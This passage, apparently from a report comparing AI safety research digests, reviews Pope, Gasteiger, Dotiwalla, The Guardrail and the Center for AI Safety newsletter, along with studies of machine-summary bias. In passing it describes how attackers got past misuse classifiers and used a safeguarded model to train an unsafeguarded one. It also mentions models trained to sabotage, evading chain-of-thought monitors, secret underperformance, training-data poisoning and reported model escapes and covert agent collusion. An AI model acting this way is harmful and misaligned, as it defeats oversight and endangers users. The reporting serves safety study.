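Pope begins by pointing out that grokking in the original paper is less sudden than people often say. Measured in training steps, the change takes up about 80% to 95% of the run. The curve appears to shoot upwards because the graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, which compresses the later part of training. He adds that grokking can be sudden in other conditions, most often when the training method explicitly penalises large weights.

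Pope then uses two later papers to question whether the effect matters for AI safety. Both research groups eliminated grokking by changing the training settings, so that the model generalised straight away. He concludes that grokking results from "moderately bad training setups", which let the model memorise first but contain some weak pressure that eventually corrects the mistake. He sees little reason to expect lessons from grokking to carry over to a very powerful AI system, whose developers would presumably have a good setup. He also says he was "way too excited" about the original paper when he first read it.

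An artificial case may still be worth studying because it is simple enough to understand completely, and Pope partly accepts this. He praises Nanda's analysis of how a small model does modular arithmetic, but thinks researchers interested in sudden changes during training have more realistic examples to study. He leaves open whether grokking could teach something about generalisation, but doesn't think it is an especially promising place to look.

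Pope was harsher about a paper that tried to unify grokking with another training effect by saying that models learn different patterns at different speeds. He thought this explained nothing, and compared it to saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to move towards the ground. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed with most of the post, but said the aim was to bring the two effects under one description, as one might generalise from bricks and rocks to all objects. The author also offered to check whether the paper needed edits.

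Another reader questioned one of Pope's own experiments, in which he had prevented a model from generalising. The reader suspected that he had stopped too early, at 30,000 steps. Pope replied with a second run in which a model trained on smaller batches did generalise within 30,000 steps.

Shah had kept strong criticism out of AN partly because he expected it to be wrong, and he dealt with authors privately before publication. Here an author replied civilly to a blunt opinion, and readers could see both. This is one case, on a forum where people are used to arguing, but it suggests that publishing blunt criticism can also work.

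Pope planned at least two more roundups that summer, the first on changing a network's behaviour while it runs. By May 2026, he had not posted a sixth roundup on the Alignment Forum.

The response to his posts may help explain why. On LessWrong, his five roundups scored between 58 and 120 points and drew between 2 and 15 comments each. In March and April 2023, between the fourth and fifth roundups, he posted two essays arguing against common reasons for expecting AI to be disastrous. One scored 359 points and drew 233 comments, and the other scored 206 points and drew 65 comments. An essay like this usually takes more work than a roundup, and forum scores measure attention rather than usefulness. Still, a researcher who wants people to discuss his strong opinions gets much more discussion for the effort by writing essays.

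### Daniel Paleka's newsletter

Paleka, an AI safety researcher, wrote 34 posts during his PhD, according to Reletter's *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter*. The newsletter dates from about 2022, so he averaged a post every five or six weeks. It was formerly called AI Safety Takes and is now named after him, and its content has changed too. The five newest posts, all seemingly from late 2025, are essays.

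In one of these, Paleka disputes an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts a task and learns from rewards. Patel had argued that models learn even less from this method, relative to the effort involved, than people had thought. Paleka uses information theory to argue that the article's "main technical point" is wrong. Shah left this kind of criticism out of AN. The scope of Paleka's newsletter has also changed, since a whole post now covers one argument where a digest would have covered several papers.

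In two other essays, Paleka discusses AI systems that predict the future and argues that even a superhuman forecaster would be only as useful as the questions people ask it. In his newest post, he encourages other researchers to write in public, and says he knows several people with interesting ideas who never write them down.

### Johannes Gasteiger's monthly selection

Gasteiger's AI Safety at the Frontier is a monthly selection of papers with the tagline "Best of AI safety research on frontier models. Obviously, subjective." In *Paper Highlights November 24*, he restricted the digest to papers and excluded posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He was writing for people who mainly follow those forums and might miss research published elsewhere. In *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights February 25*, he loosened the rule slightly, describing the selection as "primarily" concerned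 with papers.

Each issue has a paper of the month and several research highlights. Gasteiger, who works on alignment science at Anthropic, announced seven issues on social media between May and November 2025. Each covered four to eight topics and came out between one day and about two and a half weeks after the month ended.

Gasteiger's *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) covers seven papers in detail. Two share the title of paper of the month. They describe similar systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built independently to catch people who try to misuse a model. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the service. Both companies therefore start with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious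 cases to a language model to check.

Gasteiger explains what each company had to solve. Anthropic's earlier system checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new system evaluates the answer together with the conversation. Its probe averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm, and its training gives extra weight to its most confident predictions of harm. Removing either feature made attacks succeed roughly three times as often. The full system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38%.

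Google DeepMind researchers found that a standard probe trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks hidden in long ones, because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. Their best design, which takes averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps only the highest average, missed 3%.

Gasteiger then compares the two systems. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model and covers whole exchanges, whereas Google DeepMind's reads one layer and covers only inputs. Anthropic tested its system on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind tested on cyberattacks, which Gasteiger considers more difficult, and known jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) still worked against its methods more than 1% of the time. The comparison is useful to readers who might otherwise rank the systems by their headline results. Gasteiger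 also notes that both are designed to stop human misuse and that neither addresses a model that learns to hide from the probe.

He arranges several of the later items so that each follows from a weakness in the one before. The probes protect a single model, so the next paper is about attackers who combine two. They ask a safeguarded model harmless chemistry questions and use the answers to train an open model with its safeguards removed. On eight tasks related to chemical weapons, answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap between the open model and a version of Claude with its safeguards bypassed, and answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71%.

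If safeguards on a finished model can fail in this way, developers might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In the third item, researchers tried this by removing individual tokens from the training data, whereas earlier methods removed whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, removing tokens slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Gasteiger warns that medicine is easier to pick out than knowledge with both peaceful and military uses, and that the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. He also connects another of the paper's weaknesses to an earlier result from the research group EleutherAI.

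Gasteiger's opening summary is less accurate than his full text in one place. The fourth item is about whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much writing about dangerous AI. In the one-sentence summary, he writes that adding made-up documents about well-behaved AI "in midtraining" reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. In the full text, the 9% figure is for models trained with such documents throughout, and adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The "behaviour" was also just answers to multiple-choice questions, a limitation he notes further down. MLSN's one-sentence summaries had the same problem.

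In June 2026, Reletter's listing for *AI Safety at the Frontier* still showed the January issue as the newest, about four months after that issue came out. That is a long gap for a monthly digest, and there is no clear evidence that Gasteiger had resumed publishing by the autumn.

### Xerxes Dotiwalla's weekly list

Dotiwalla's digest, AI Safety Papers, comes out more often than Gasteiger's. Reletter's *AI Safety Papers* page gives his position as "AGI Alignment @ Google DeepMind" and describes the digest as a roughly weekly selection of new papers from arXiv, the site where most machine-learning researchers post their work first. The digest links to a full list of the papers, so it is the only one of the five with something like Shah's public spreadsheet.

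Dotiwalla published *AI Safety Papers* on 12 of the 19 Fridays from 25 April to 29 August 2025, with a longest gap of four weeks. At that rate, the 62 issues that Reletter counted in spring 2026 would have taken just under two years, so he probably started around the middle of 2024. This estimate is rough because his pace may have varied. Three issues came out a week apart that spring, but it is unclear what happened to the digest afterward.

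Each issue's title describes two or three papers in a few words each, and a line beginning "Also" lists several more. Together, the title and that line name five to eight items in each of the four newest issues. Most items are research. Of 16 issues from 2025 and 2026, 14 have titles that begin with research. The title of the 27 June 2025 issue begins with the US Congress starting to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and the newest begins with the system card for Mythos. Anthropic reports its safety tests of that model in the system card.

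The newest issue lists four papers after the system card, on ways to reduce reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted), a test related to dictatorship, the effect of misalignment on groups of agents, and chatbots whose flattery feeds users' delusions. Dotiwalla states without qualification that sycophantic chatbots "cause delusional spiraling". This is a strong causal claim, and a reader would have to check whether the researchers observed real users, ran an experiment or built a theoretical model.

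Such short entries are also hard to combine. On 11 July 2025, Dotiwalla listed a finding that models struggle to evade monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Five weeks later he listed a finding that models can secretly underperform in tests despite such monitoring. In spring 2026 he listed a paper on predicting when training makes the reasoning impossible to monitor, and another in which training on documents about monitoring led models to obscure their reasoning. All four findings could be true, each for different models and tasks. The entries alone don't show which conditions matter, and someone deciding whether to rely on such monitoring would want to know that. They are even shorter than what Shah called advertisements, and are most useful to specialists who already know the debate and want to find the paper.

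### Employees writing about their employers' papers

Gasteiger lists Anthropic among the institutions behind five of the seven papers in his January 2026 issue. The digest covers safety research on the most capable models, and few organisations can do as much of that as Anthropic. Researchers also tend to know their colleagues' work best. These reasons could explain the pattern without favouritism, but checking would require comparing his choices with all the papers that came out that month.

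He reports findings from these papers even when they are awkward for Anthropic. In the study of attacks that combine two models, which is partly Anthropic's work, attackers closed 49% of the gap despite the company's classifiers by disguising their questions as ones about making food or soap. Gasteiger concludes that safeguards on a model's outputs have "fundamental limits" and expects the threat to get worse.

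In another Anthropic paper, researchers trained three models to sabotage work related to Anthropic and gave them to an auditor along with two normal ones. Using an automated tool, the auditor identified all five correctly, but the tool alone flagged only the most blatant saboteur. Gasteiger stresses that someone had to read the other two saboteurs' transcripts by hand, which would be difficult if sabotage were rare. He also reports that the saboteurs did not try to hide.

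Gasteiger faults the study of writing about AI, the only one of the seven with no authors from an AI company, for training each model only once. The same objection applies with more force to the audit, since one person's success with five models is weak evidence about how well audits work in general. Yet he calls it the first validation that current audits can catch overt saboteurs and doesn't mention the small sample. He also gives the writing study's limitations in his own voice but attributes several of the audit's to its authors. However, he ends the item on the writing study by calling its main finding "well-supported", and this is one comparison in one issue, so it would take many more issues to establish a pattern.

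Gasteiger names the institutions behind the papers in his items but doesn't mention that he works at one of them. He discloses this on his social media profile, where he adds that his opinions are his own. His biography in the newsletter directory describes him only as a research scientist working on AI safety and alignment. A short notice in each issue would let new readers judge for themselves whether his job affects his coverage.

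Dotiwalla's entries mention Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic's Mythos but never his employer, Google DeepMind. Most name no institution, so readers can't tell from them whether he gives his employer's papers special treatment.

### What survives of the Alignment Newsletter

Gasteiger's January issue resembles AN more than MLSN does, and general news digests resemble it even less. He names a limitation for six of the seven papers, while MLSN's writers did so for nine of the 22 summaries in the four issues examined earlier. The exception is the study of attacks that combine two models, where he doesn't discuss how much eight tasks can show about real chemical weapons. He also explains methods and says how most of the papers relate to earlier ones. This is only one issue, and some of the limitations come from the papers themselves.

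Gasteiger's digest lacks two of AN's features. The first is a separate heading for the writer's own views, which Shah used. Gasteiger usually puts judgement in the last paragraph of an item, mixed with context and points the researchers conceded, so readers can't always tell whose assessment they are reading. The second is coverage of forum posts, which Gasteiger left out on purpose. That makes sense for readers who already follow the forums, but it excludes the conceptual arguments that took up much of AN. The stated rules of both newer digests would exclude an essay like Katja Grace's, which Apart summarised in 2022.

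The other missing features are split across different digests. Pope marked his opinions as clearly as Shah did and was more willing to disagree publicly, but he relied on abstracts to explain the papers. Dotiwalla keeps a full list of papers. A researcher who wanted everything the Alignment Newsletter offered would need several of these digests, and they have rarely all been running at the same time.

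Shah and his contributors put 15 to 20 hours into each issue and kept going for more than four years. Pope found funding but published only one more roundup. Apart had a team but stopped within eight months. None of the writers seems to have found someone to take over their digest, and readers may not notice when a digest has ended. Reletter still lists Apart's newsletter as "Active" three years after its last issue.

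## Digests selected or summarised by software

Shah spent most of his time on the Alignment Newsletter reading and summarising papers, and a language model can now do a version of both in far less time. In January 2026 a weekly email called The Guardrail (2026) began using a language model to choose ten AI safety papers from the hundreds that appear on arXiv each week.

The Guardrail was built by one person, who had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, and announced the tool on the EA Forum in *The Guardrail a free tool for tracking AI safety research*. Every day, the software collects new papers from arXiv, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, assesses whether each is relevant to AI safety. The model then sorts the relevant papers into ten areas, such as evaluations or governance, adds tags from a list of 52, and condenses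 each abstract into one or two sentences. Once a week, the site ranks the papers by significance and novelty and emails the top ten to subscribers. The rest stay on the website, which serves some of the same purposes as Shah's public spreadsheet.

The developer admits that the model wrongly includes some papers and wrongly rejects others, but thinks it "catches most things". The announcement includes no figures to support this. Checking it would require reading a sample of the rejected papers and counting how many belonged in the digest.

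The Guardrail sent 12 issues between 12 January and 30 March 2026. Each gave a count of papers "reviewed", ranging from 664 to 1,352. The counts total 10,414, and about one paper in 87 reached the email. It's unclear what "reviewed" means. Researchers post far more machine-learning papers than this to arXiv in a week, so the counts probably include only papers that passed a first filter. In May, the count rose from 839 in one issue to 2,591 in the next. Many researchers post papers around the spring deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which may explain part of the jump, and a change to the filter could explain the rest.

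That issue of The Guardrail, which came out on or before 22 May, is the latest found, and it is unclear whether the digest was still running by the autumn. A digest like this doesn't depend on a writer's spare time, but somebody still has to pay for the model and fix the software.

### Scores and verdicts

Each issue has five top papers and five "honorable mentions". A top paper gets a one-sentence verdict headed "Why it matters", a short summary, an overall score, and separate scores out of ten for significance, novelty and quality. An honorable mention gets only a verdict. The table covers three issues, with 30 verdicts, 15 of them on top papers. A verdict counts as naming a weakness if it mentions a flaw in the paper itself, not just in the AI systems the paper is about.

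| Issue (2026) | Papers reviewed | Top papers scoring 9, 9 and 8 | Top summaries that break off | Verdicts containing "critical" | Verdicts naming a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 698 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 26 January | 664 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 23 February | 681 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The scores barely distinguish one top paper from another. All 15 got 9 for novelty, and 14 got 8 for quality. Some bunching is natural among the best five of several hundred, but the three printed scores also don't fully determine the ranking. In the February issue of The Guardrail, four papers scored 9 for significance, 9 for novelty and 8 for quality, yet two have an overall score of 9.0 and the other two 8.4. Something not listed in the email must also affect the overall score. The code is public, so a reader who can program could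 look for it there.

It is also unclear whether the model reads more than the abstract before it scores a paper. If it doesn't, the quality score means little, because an abstract rarely has enough detail about sample sizes, controls or statistical methods to judge them. On 2 February The Guardrail featured a study of peer reviews written with language models. According to its summary, the ratings in those reviews were bunched together and lenient towards weak papers. The digest's own scores are also bunched, but they would have to be compared with expert ratings to tell whether they are lenient.

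Three verdicts, two on evaluation and one on interpretability, give an idea of how much a reader can learn from one sentence.

The first is on COMPASS, a test of whether models obey an organisation's own rules about what they may and may not do. The verdict calls it a "crucial framework" that reveals "a significant weakness in handling prohibitions" and a "major risk" for businesses. The summary, which is more useful, reports that models follow lists of permitted requests but fail to enforce lists of forbidden ones, "refusing only 13", where the text stops, presumably partway through a percentage or a range. A reader could check a refusal rate against the paper more easily than a "major risk", which also depends on how often people send forbidden requests and what happens when a model complies.

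The second is on Project Ariadne, a method for testing whether an AI agent's written reasoning leads to its answer. The researcher changes a step in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The issue's introduction describes the paper as "proving" that such reasoning is often made up after the fact. An experiment can measure how often answers stay the same for particular models and tasks, but it can't prove this about written reasoning in general. An answer might also stay the same because the model noticed the altered step and corrected it. The email doesn't include a rate or the names of the models tested, or relate the result to earlier work on the same question.

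The 26 January issue of The Guardrail lists a method for extracting circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular computation, from large language models. It calls the method "a crucial step towards understanding and controlling their behavior" but doesn't mention a result. To test the claim, a reader would need to know how much of a model's behaviour the extracted circuits reproduce, and whether changing a circuit changes the behaviour as predicted.

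"Critical" appears in 18 of the 30 verdicts, and 24 contain "critical", "crucial" or some form of "significant". The top 1% of a week's papers may well deserve strong words, but words that apply to most of the list don't help a reader choose from it. "Significant" is especially unhelpful because in writing about research it often means that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, a sense it has in none of the verdicts. Shah gave reasons for his opinions, so a reader could point out errors in them.

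Ten of the 15 summaries stop in the middle of a sentence. An eleventh may also be cut off. It reports that a way of rewording harmful requests succeeded over 90% of the time "on models like Claude 3." Anthropic also released models numbered 3.5 and 3.7, and a cut at the decimal point would leave exactly these words. The fault appeared in the first issue and was still there six weeks later. Probably nobody read the emails before they went out, because anyone who did would have noticed it.

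The Guardrail is better at finding papers than at judging them. Its choices include safety benchmarks for African and South Asian languages, which a digest about the most advanced models could easily miss. But the 20 papers in its issues of 12 and 26 January leave out work in Gasteiger's January selection, including the misuse probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the attack that combines two models, and the audit of models trained to sabotage. These omissions are weak evidence of a bad filter, because the two issues cover only two weeks of the month and the software can pick only papers on arXiv. They do suggest that the two digests are poor substitutes for each other.

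### The alignment research feed

A second site offers a personalised feed of AI safety research, with a one- or two-sentence summary under each title. It doesn't state how it chooses items or who writes the summaries. A language model probably writes them, but this is a guess based on their uniform style.

Besides papers, the feed in spring 2026 included many forum essays, podcast episodes, policy articles and other newsletters, such as Jack Clark's *Import AI*. It therefore includes the conceptual work that The Guardrail and Gasteiger leave out, but some of its entries are summaries of summaries. The entry for issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter mentions confessions, hacking agents, stolen model weights and disempowerment, but gives no findings about them. Someone who wants to know whether the confession method worked has to open the newsletter and then perhaps the paper.

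Other entries are better. One, on a method for predicting which kinds of reward hacking will appear during training, contains more criticism than any of The Guardrail's 30 verdicts. It includes warnings that the method's absolute estimates are unreliable early on and that researchers still need to test it in real training runs.

The entry on an Anthropic study of emotion concepts inside a language model is worse. It describes how these internal representations affect what the model does, then adds that such models "do not have subjective experiences". Experiments on internal representations can show what influences a model's output, but they can't settle whether the model has experiences. A reader can't tell from the entry whether the researchers made this claim or whether a person or software added it while shortening their text.

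### Tests of machine summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines whether summaries make broader claims than their sources. It covers 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles.

They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or a word like "many" (as in "parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how often broad conclusions appeared in the summaries and in the originals. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When they simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise those abstracts, 65 of its summaries had one, which they reported as overgeneralisation in 45% of cases. Across different prompts, the rate of overgeneralisation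 for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B ranged from 26% to 73%.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's overgeneralisation rate rose from 26% to 67%. They also compared machine summaries of medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the machine summaries.

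The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for this work because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, the evidence for the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is weak. It wrote broad conclusions for 40 of the 100 medical abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 did so for 41. The ChatGPT-4.5 result is statistically significant and the Claude result just missed the threshold, so there is little reason to treat these two models differently.

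The measure is also strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", which many readers would barely notice. Machine-learning researchers often write their own abstracts in the present tense and about models in general, so a broad conclusion in an AI safety digest may match the abstract. When The Guardrail reports that models "fail to enforce denylists", that is a broad conclusion by this definition, but it is an overgeneralisation only if the abstract made a narrower claim.

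None of the ten models was a Gemini model, and all are now old. The 2026 studies of newer models measure other things. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowd workers, ranking the summaries blind, preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent, so readers who judge digests by how smoothly they read will tend to overrate those written by these models.

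Liu and colleagues also found that human summaries of science news scored below the models' average when anything missing from the source counted as an error. Their scores recovered when the researchers checked claims against outside knowledge, because people add true background on purpose more often than models do. Shah's explanations would have scored badly on the first kind of check because they included invented examples and links to older work.

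Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that the problem persists. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 51 clinical trial summaries written by three models, on a scale from one to three, where three is fully faithful. The summaries averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics correctly but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that the trial record didn't support. If digests are similar, the statistics in an entry deserve more trust than its explanation of why they matter. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated sweeping scientific statements higher than either laypeople or scientists did. It suggests this could be why models write so many of them, and advises caution in using ChatGPT-5 to summarise science.

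Some evidence points the other way. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarised a medical consensus statement on knee rehabilitation in up to 300 words. But the study used only one source document, and a small test can easily miss a real difference.

In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 summaries that biomedical researchers had written of published papers. At about 25 words each, these are the closest match to a digest entry. Lyu and Ke also had five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) summarise the papers' abstracts. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. On standard readability formulas, the researchers' summaries were easier to read than the abstracts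 and the models' were harder. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models use too much jargon. The Guardrail's summary of Project Ariadne has the same fault. It opens with the explanation that the method "uses SCMs and do-calculus to audit CoT faithfulness", which helps only readers who already know all three terms.

One advantage of software over a human writer is that its settings can be published and changed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The Guardrail's announcement and emails don't give its temperature. *Trial Files*, which describes a digest of clinical trials for doctors, gives the temperature, the models used, the dates of each switch between them, and the instruction given to each model: "You are a helpful physician assistant."

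## The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter

The Center for AI Safety started its AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) in April 2023 and published issue 86 on 24 November 2026. Digests that rely on one person's spare time often stop when that person gets busy, and the Center avoided this by hiring writers. AISN came out about weekly until August 2023 and has usually come out every two or three weeks since. The Center published 28 issues in 2023, 17 in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 19 in the first eleven months of 2026.

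Hendrycks is credited as a writer on nearly every issue, but his co-writers have changed. The newsletter's credits on the EA Forum list Aidan O'Gara from issue 2 and Corin Katzke from issue 16 (July 2023). Katzke became the main writer in the spring of 2024. In September 2025 he told readers that he was leaving to study law and that the Center was looking for a new writer. Alice Blair, who also writes MLSN, worked on issue 65 that October, and Nick Stockton worked on the next three. Laura Hiscott was the main writer by June 2026. Unlike the Alignment Newsletter, AISN has survived changes of main writer.

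Most issues have two or three stories, followed by a list of short news items with links. Each paragraph of a story usually begins with a bold sentence that gives its main point, so readers can skim. Three issues in 2025 had only one story each, on New York's RAISE Act, GPT-5 and California's SB 53. The newsletter also has a podcast edition, in which an issue usually lasts between nine and 14 minutes.

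The newsletter's tagline is "The latest news on AI Safety", and its writers promise that readers need "no technical background". The Center recommends MLSN for technical safety research in its podcast notes, and its list of recommended newsletters describes MLSN as the place for "highly technical safety news". This division works well only when both newsletters are coming out. During MLSN's long lull, from September 2023 to the middle of 2025, the Center published about 35 issues of AISN.

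### What leads each issue

If digests moved from research to news and policy, AISN's lead stories might show the change. The table below is an original count, since the Center publishes no such breakdown. It categorizes each issue by the first item named in its title.

"Research" means a paper, a benchmark or a review of evidence, whether by the Center or anyone else. "Law and government" covers laws, courts, official plans, armed forces, and agreements that governments arrange. "Politics and opinion" covers elections, lobbying, open letters and public argument. The Center's "own activities" are its launches, public statements and annual reviews.

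| Year | Issues counted | Research | Law and government | Companies and products | Incidents and misuse | Politics and opinion | Own activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2024 | 17 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 22 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 (to 24 November) | 19 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 83 | 13 | 30 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 5 |

The titles come from the podcast, the EA Forum copies, the lists of Hendrycks's posts as Dan H, and the Center for AI Safety's *Sitemap* (2026). The table leaves out issue 1, whose title doesn't mention a story, and issues 10 and 11, for which no title turned up.

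AISN led with policy as early as its third issue, so on this evidence it didn't turn from research to policy. Research led at most about a quarter of issues in any year. The two policy categories, law and politics, together led 44% of issues in 2023, peaked at 71% in 2024, then fell to 50% in 2025 and 42% in 2026. Company and product news led 12% to 21% of issues each year.

The clearest change is the rise of incidents and misuse as the lead topic, from no issues in 2024 or 2025 to six in 2026. This probably reflects events more than a change in editorial taste. For instance, issue 78 leads with internal models escaping from OpenAI and Anthropic, and issue 79 with OpenAI agents that secretly cooperated before carrying out cyberattacks, both stories that almost any AI safety newsletter would have led with.

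Research was the lead story in only one issue in 2026 (issue 72, on AI wellbeing), compared with five in 2025. The drop could be due to chance. If the six research leads had been scattered at random among the two years' 41 issues, 2026 would have received one or none about 13% of the time. Research also continued to appear below the lead story. The second story in issue 74 is about a paper on AI betrayal, and the subtitles of issues 76 and 82 mention recent benchmark scores and a new test of how readily models cheat.

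Several classifications are debatable. Issue 8 leads with "Rogue AIs", which counts as research here but could be public argument. Issue 49 leads with a paper on national strategy, which could count as policy. Issue 70 leads with layoffs, which fit none of the categories well and count here as company news.

In four of issues 29 to 68, three of them from the spring of 2024, the title also begins with a story other than the first one in the text. Sorting those four by the first story in the text would reduce the research total from 13 to 11, and law and government would still be the largest category by a wide margin.

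### Research below the lead

AISN's titles and subtitles usually name two or three stories, which allows a broader count. In 2023, 12 of the 25 issues named a piece of research in the title or subtitle, compared with 5 of 17 in 2024, 7 of 22 in 2025 and at least 4 of 19 in 2026. This drop from about half of the issues to a third or fewer is the best evidence of a shift within AISN.

The newsletter's share of research fell in the autumn of 2023. Issue 23, on 4 October, included representation engineering, a way of reading and changing a model's internal activity. None of the next eight issues named any research. They covered the White House's executive order on AI, the UK's AI Safety Summit, the crisis on OpenAI's board and the EU's AI Act. Research returned in March 2024 but never regained its earlier share. Part of the later decline occurred because many issues in 2025 had only one or two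 stories, which left less room for research.

The podcast's notes list when each story begins, which allows another check. Research took up about 12% of the time spent on stories in 15 issues from 2024 and about 22% in 21 issues from 2025. (These figures leave out the lists of links, the 2024 annual review and one issue from each year that had no start times.) Research led 12% of issues in 2024 and 23% in 2025, so the lead stories represent the contents well for those two years.

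For a single issue, though, the title can be a poor guide to its contents. The title of issue 42 leads with Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, but that story lasts just over a minute and a half, while the one on OpenAI's o1 model lasts nearly five minutes. The title of issue 33 leads with the risk of biological weapons, the fourth story in the text but by far the longest.

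One issue from each year gives an idea of the range:

| Issue | Date | Share of the stories given to research |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | September 2023 | None; all six items are on US laws and proposals |
| 32 | March 2024 | A little over half |
| 48 | February 2025 | All, on two papers from the Center |
| 74 | June 2026 | More than half of the first two stories, on one paper from the Center |

Issue 32 opens with a benchmark of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which the Center made with the company Scale AI. The questions stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a developer can use them to estimate how much a model knows that might be dangerous. The developer can then try "unlearning", which means altering the model to remove this knowledge, and ask the questions again. The next story is about language models getting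 better at forecasting. The longest story, at six and a half minutes, is about proposals for private companies to act as regulators.

### Where the writers judge

Issue 74 of AISN leads with an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV. In about 330 words, Hiscott summarises what the Pope wrote about work, weapons and human relationships, then reports how critics responded. Some pointed out that he never mentions superintelligence or the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. Others thought he avoided hard questions about machines that surpass human intelligence. Hiscott usefully adds that an earlier Church document, from January 2025, did discuss superintelligence and existential risk.

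The next story, about 560 words long, covers the Center's own paper on betrayal. The paper argues that rival states, companies and angry workers all have reasons to turn AI systems against their users. One cheap way is to post text, images or code containing hidden patterns online, where developers may collect it as training data. Developers need a large part of the internet to train a leading model, so they cannot reliably filter out every poisoned sample. According to the paper, leaders who understand this should hesitate before giving AI systems important tasks, especially AI research, because a disloyal system could pass its disloyalty on to a more advanced successor. The Center calls this effect "deterrence by betrayal" and expects it to slow the race to build more powerful AI.

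Hiscott explains all of this clearly but reports no criticism of the argument, which has obvious weak points. It works only if leaders fear betrayal more than they fear falling behind a rival. Many may not take the danger seriously until a betrayal has happened, and by then the harm the deterrent was meant to prevent would have begun. Hiscott connects the paper to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the Center published a year earlier, but only to explain that the two complement each other.

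The third story is closer to critical synthesis, because it compares a new result with older ones and cites an expert on the difference. An OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how to place a given number of points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Hiscott notes that AISN had reported other mathematical results by AI in February, and that experts had called those problems relatively obscure. She quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who considered this the first clear case of AI solving a really well-known problem.

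The issue's introduction also mistakenly previews stories on AI safety in mainstream politics and on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which were the subjects of issue 73. The Center has made other slips, such as using the number 63 twice in 2025 and skipping 64. The newsletter's own list of titles gives the number 49 to *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the podcast uses that number again for issue 50. These slips matter little, but readers might not catch a more serious error, as none of the 29 early issues listed on the EA Forum received more than three comments there.

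AISN's writers give their own opinions more freely about governments and companies. In May 2024, after 16 companies signed safety commitments linked to a summit in Seoul, they titled issue 36 "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". Four weeks earlier, they had published some evidence for this from a Politico report, which said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to let the UK AI Safety Institute test their models before release, despite promises to the Institute. Only Google DeepMind had given it access.

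Issue 56 of the AI Safety Newsletter argued that Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 showed the danger of relying on voluntary rules. Issue 61 said that GPT-5 was not a large step beyond its competitors and that nobody should have expected one. In September 2025, the newsletter called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

AISN therefore contains plenty of judgements, but most concern policy. They appear in the main text without a heading like Shah's, and a reader can't tell whether a verdict belongs to one writer, to all of them or to the Center. The verdicts quoted here also lean towards binding rules for AI companies. That position may well be right, but the Center also campaigns for it, and counts advocacy as one of its three areas of work, along with research and building up the field.

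On technical questions, issue 33 seems to come closest to what the Alignment Newsletter did. In a seven-minute read, it returns to the old question of how far AI increases the risk from biological weapons and updates the answer using new experiments by the research organisation RAND, OpenAI and others.

### The Center's own papers

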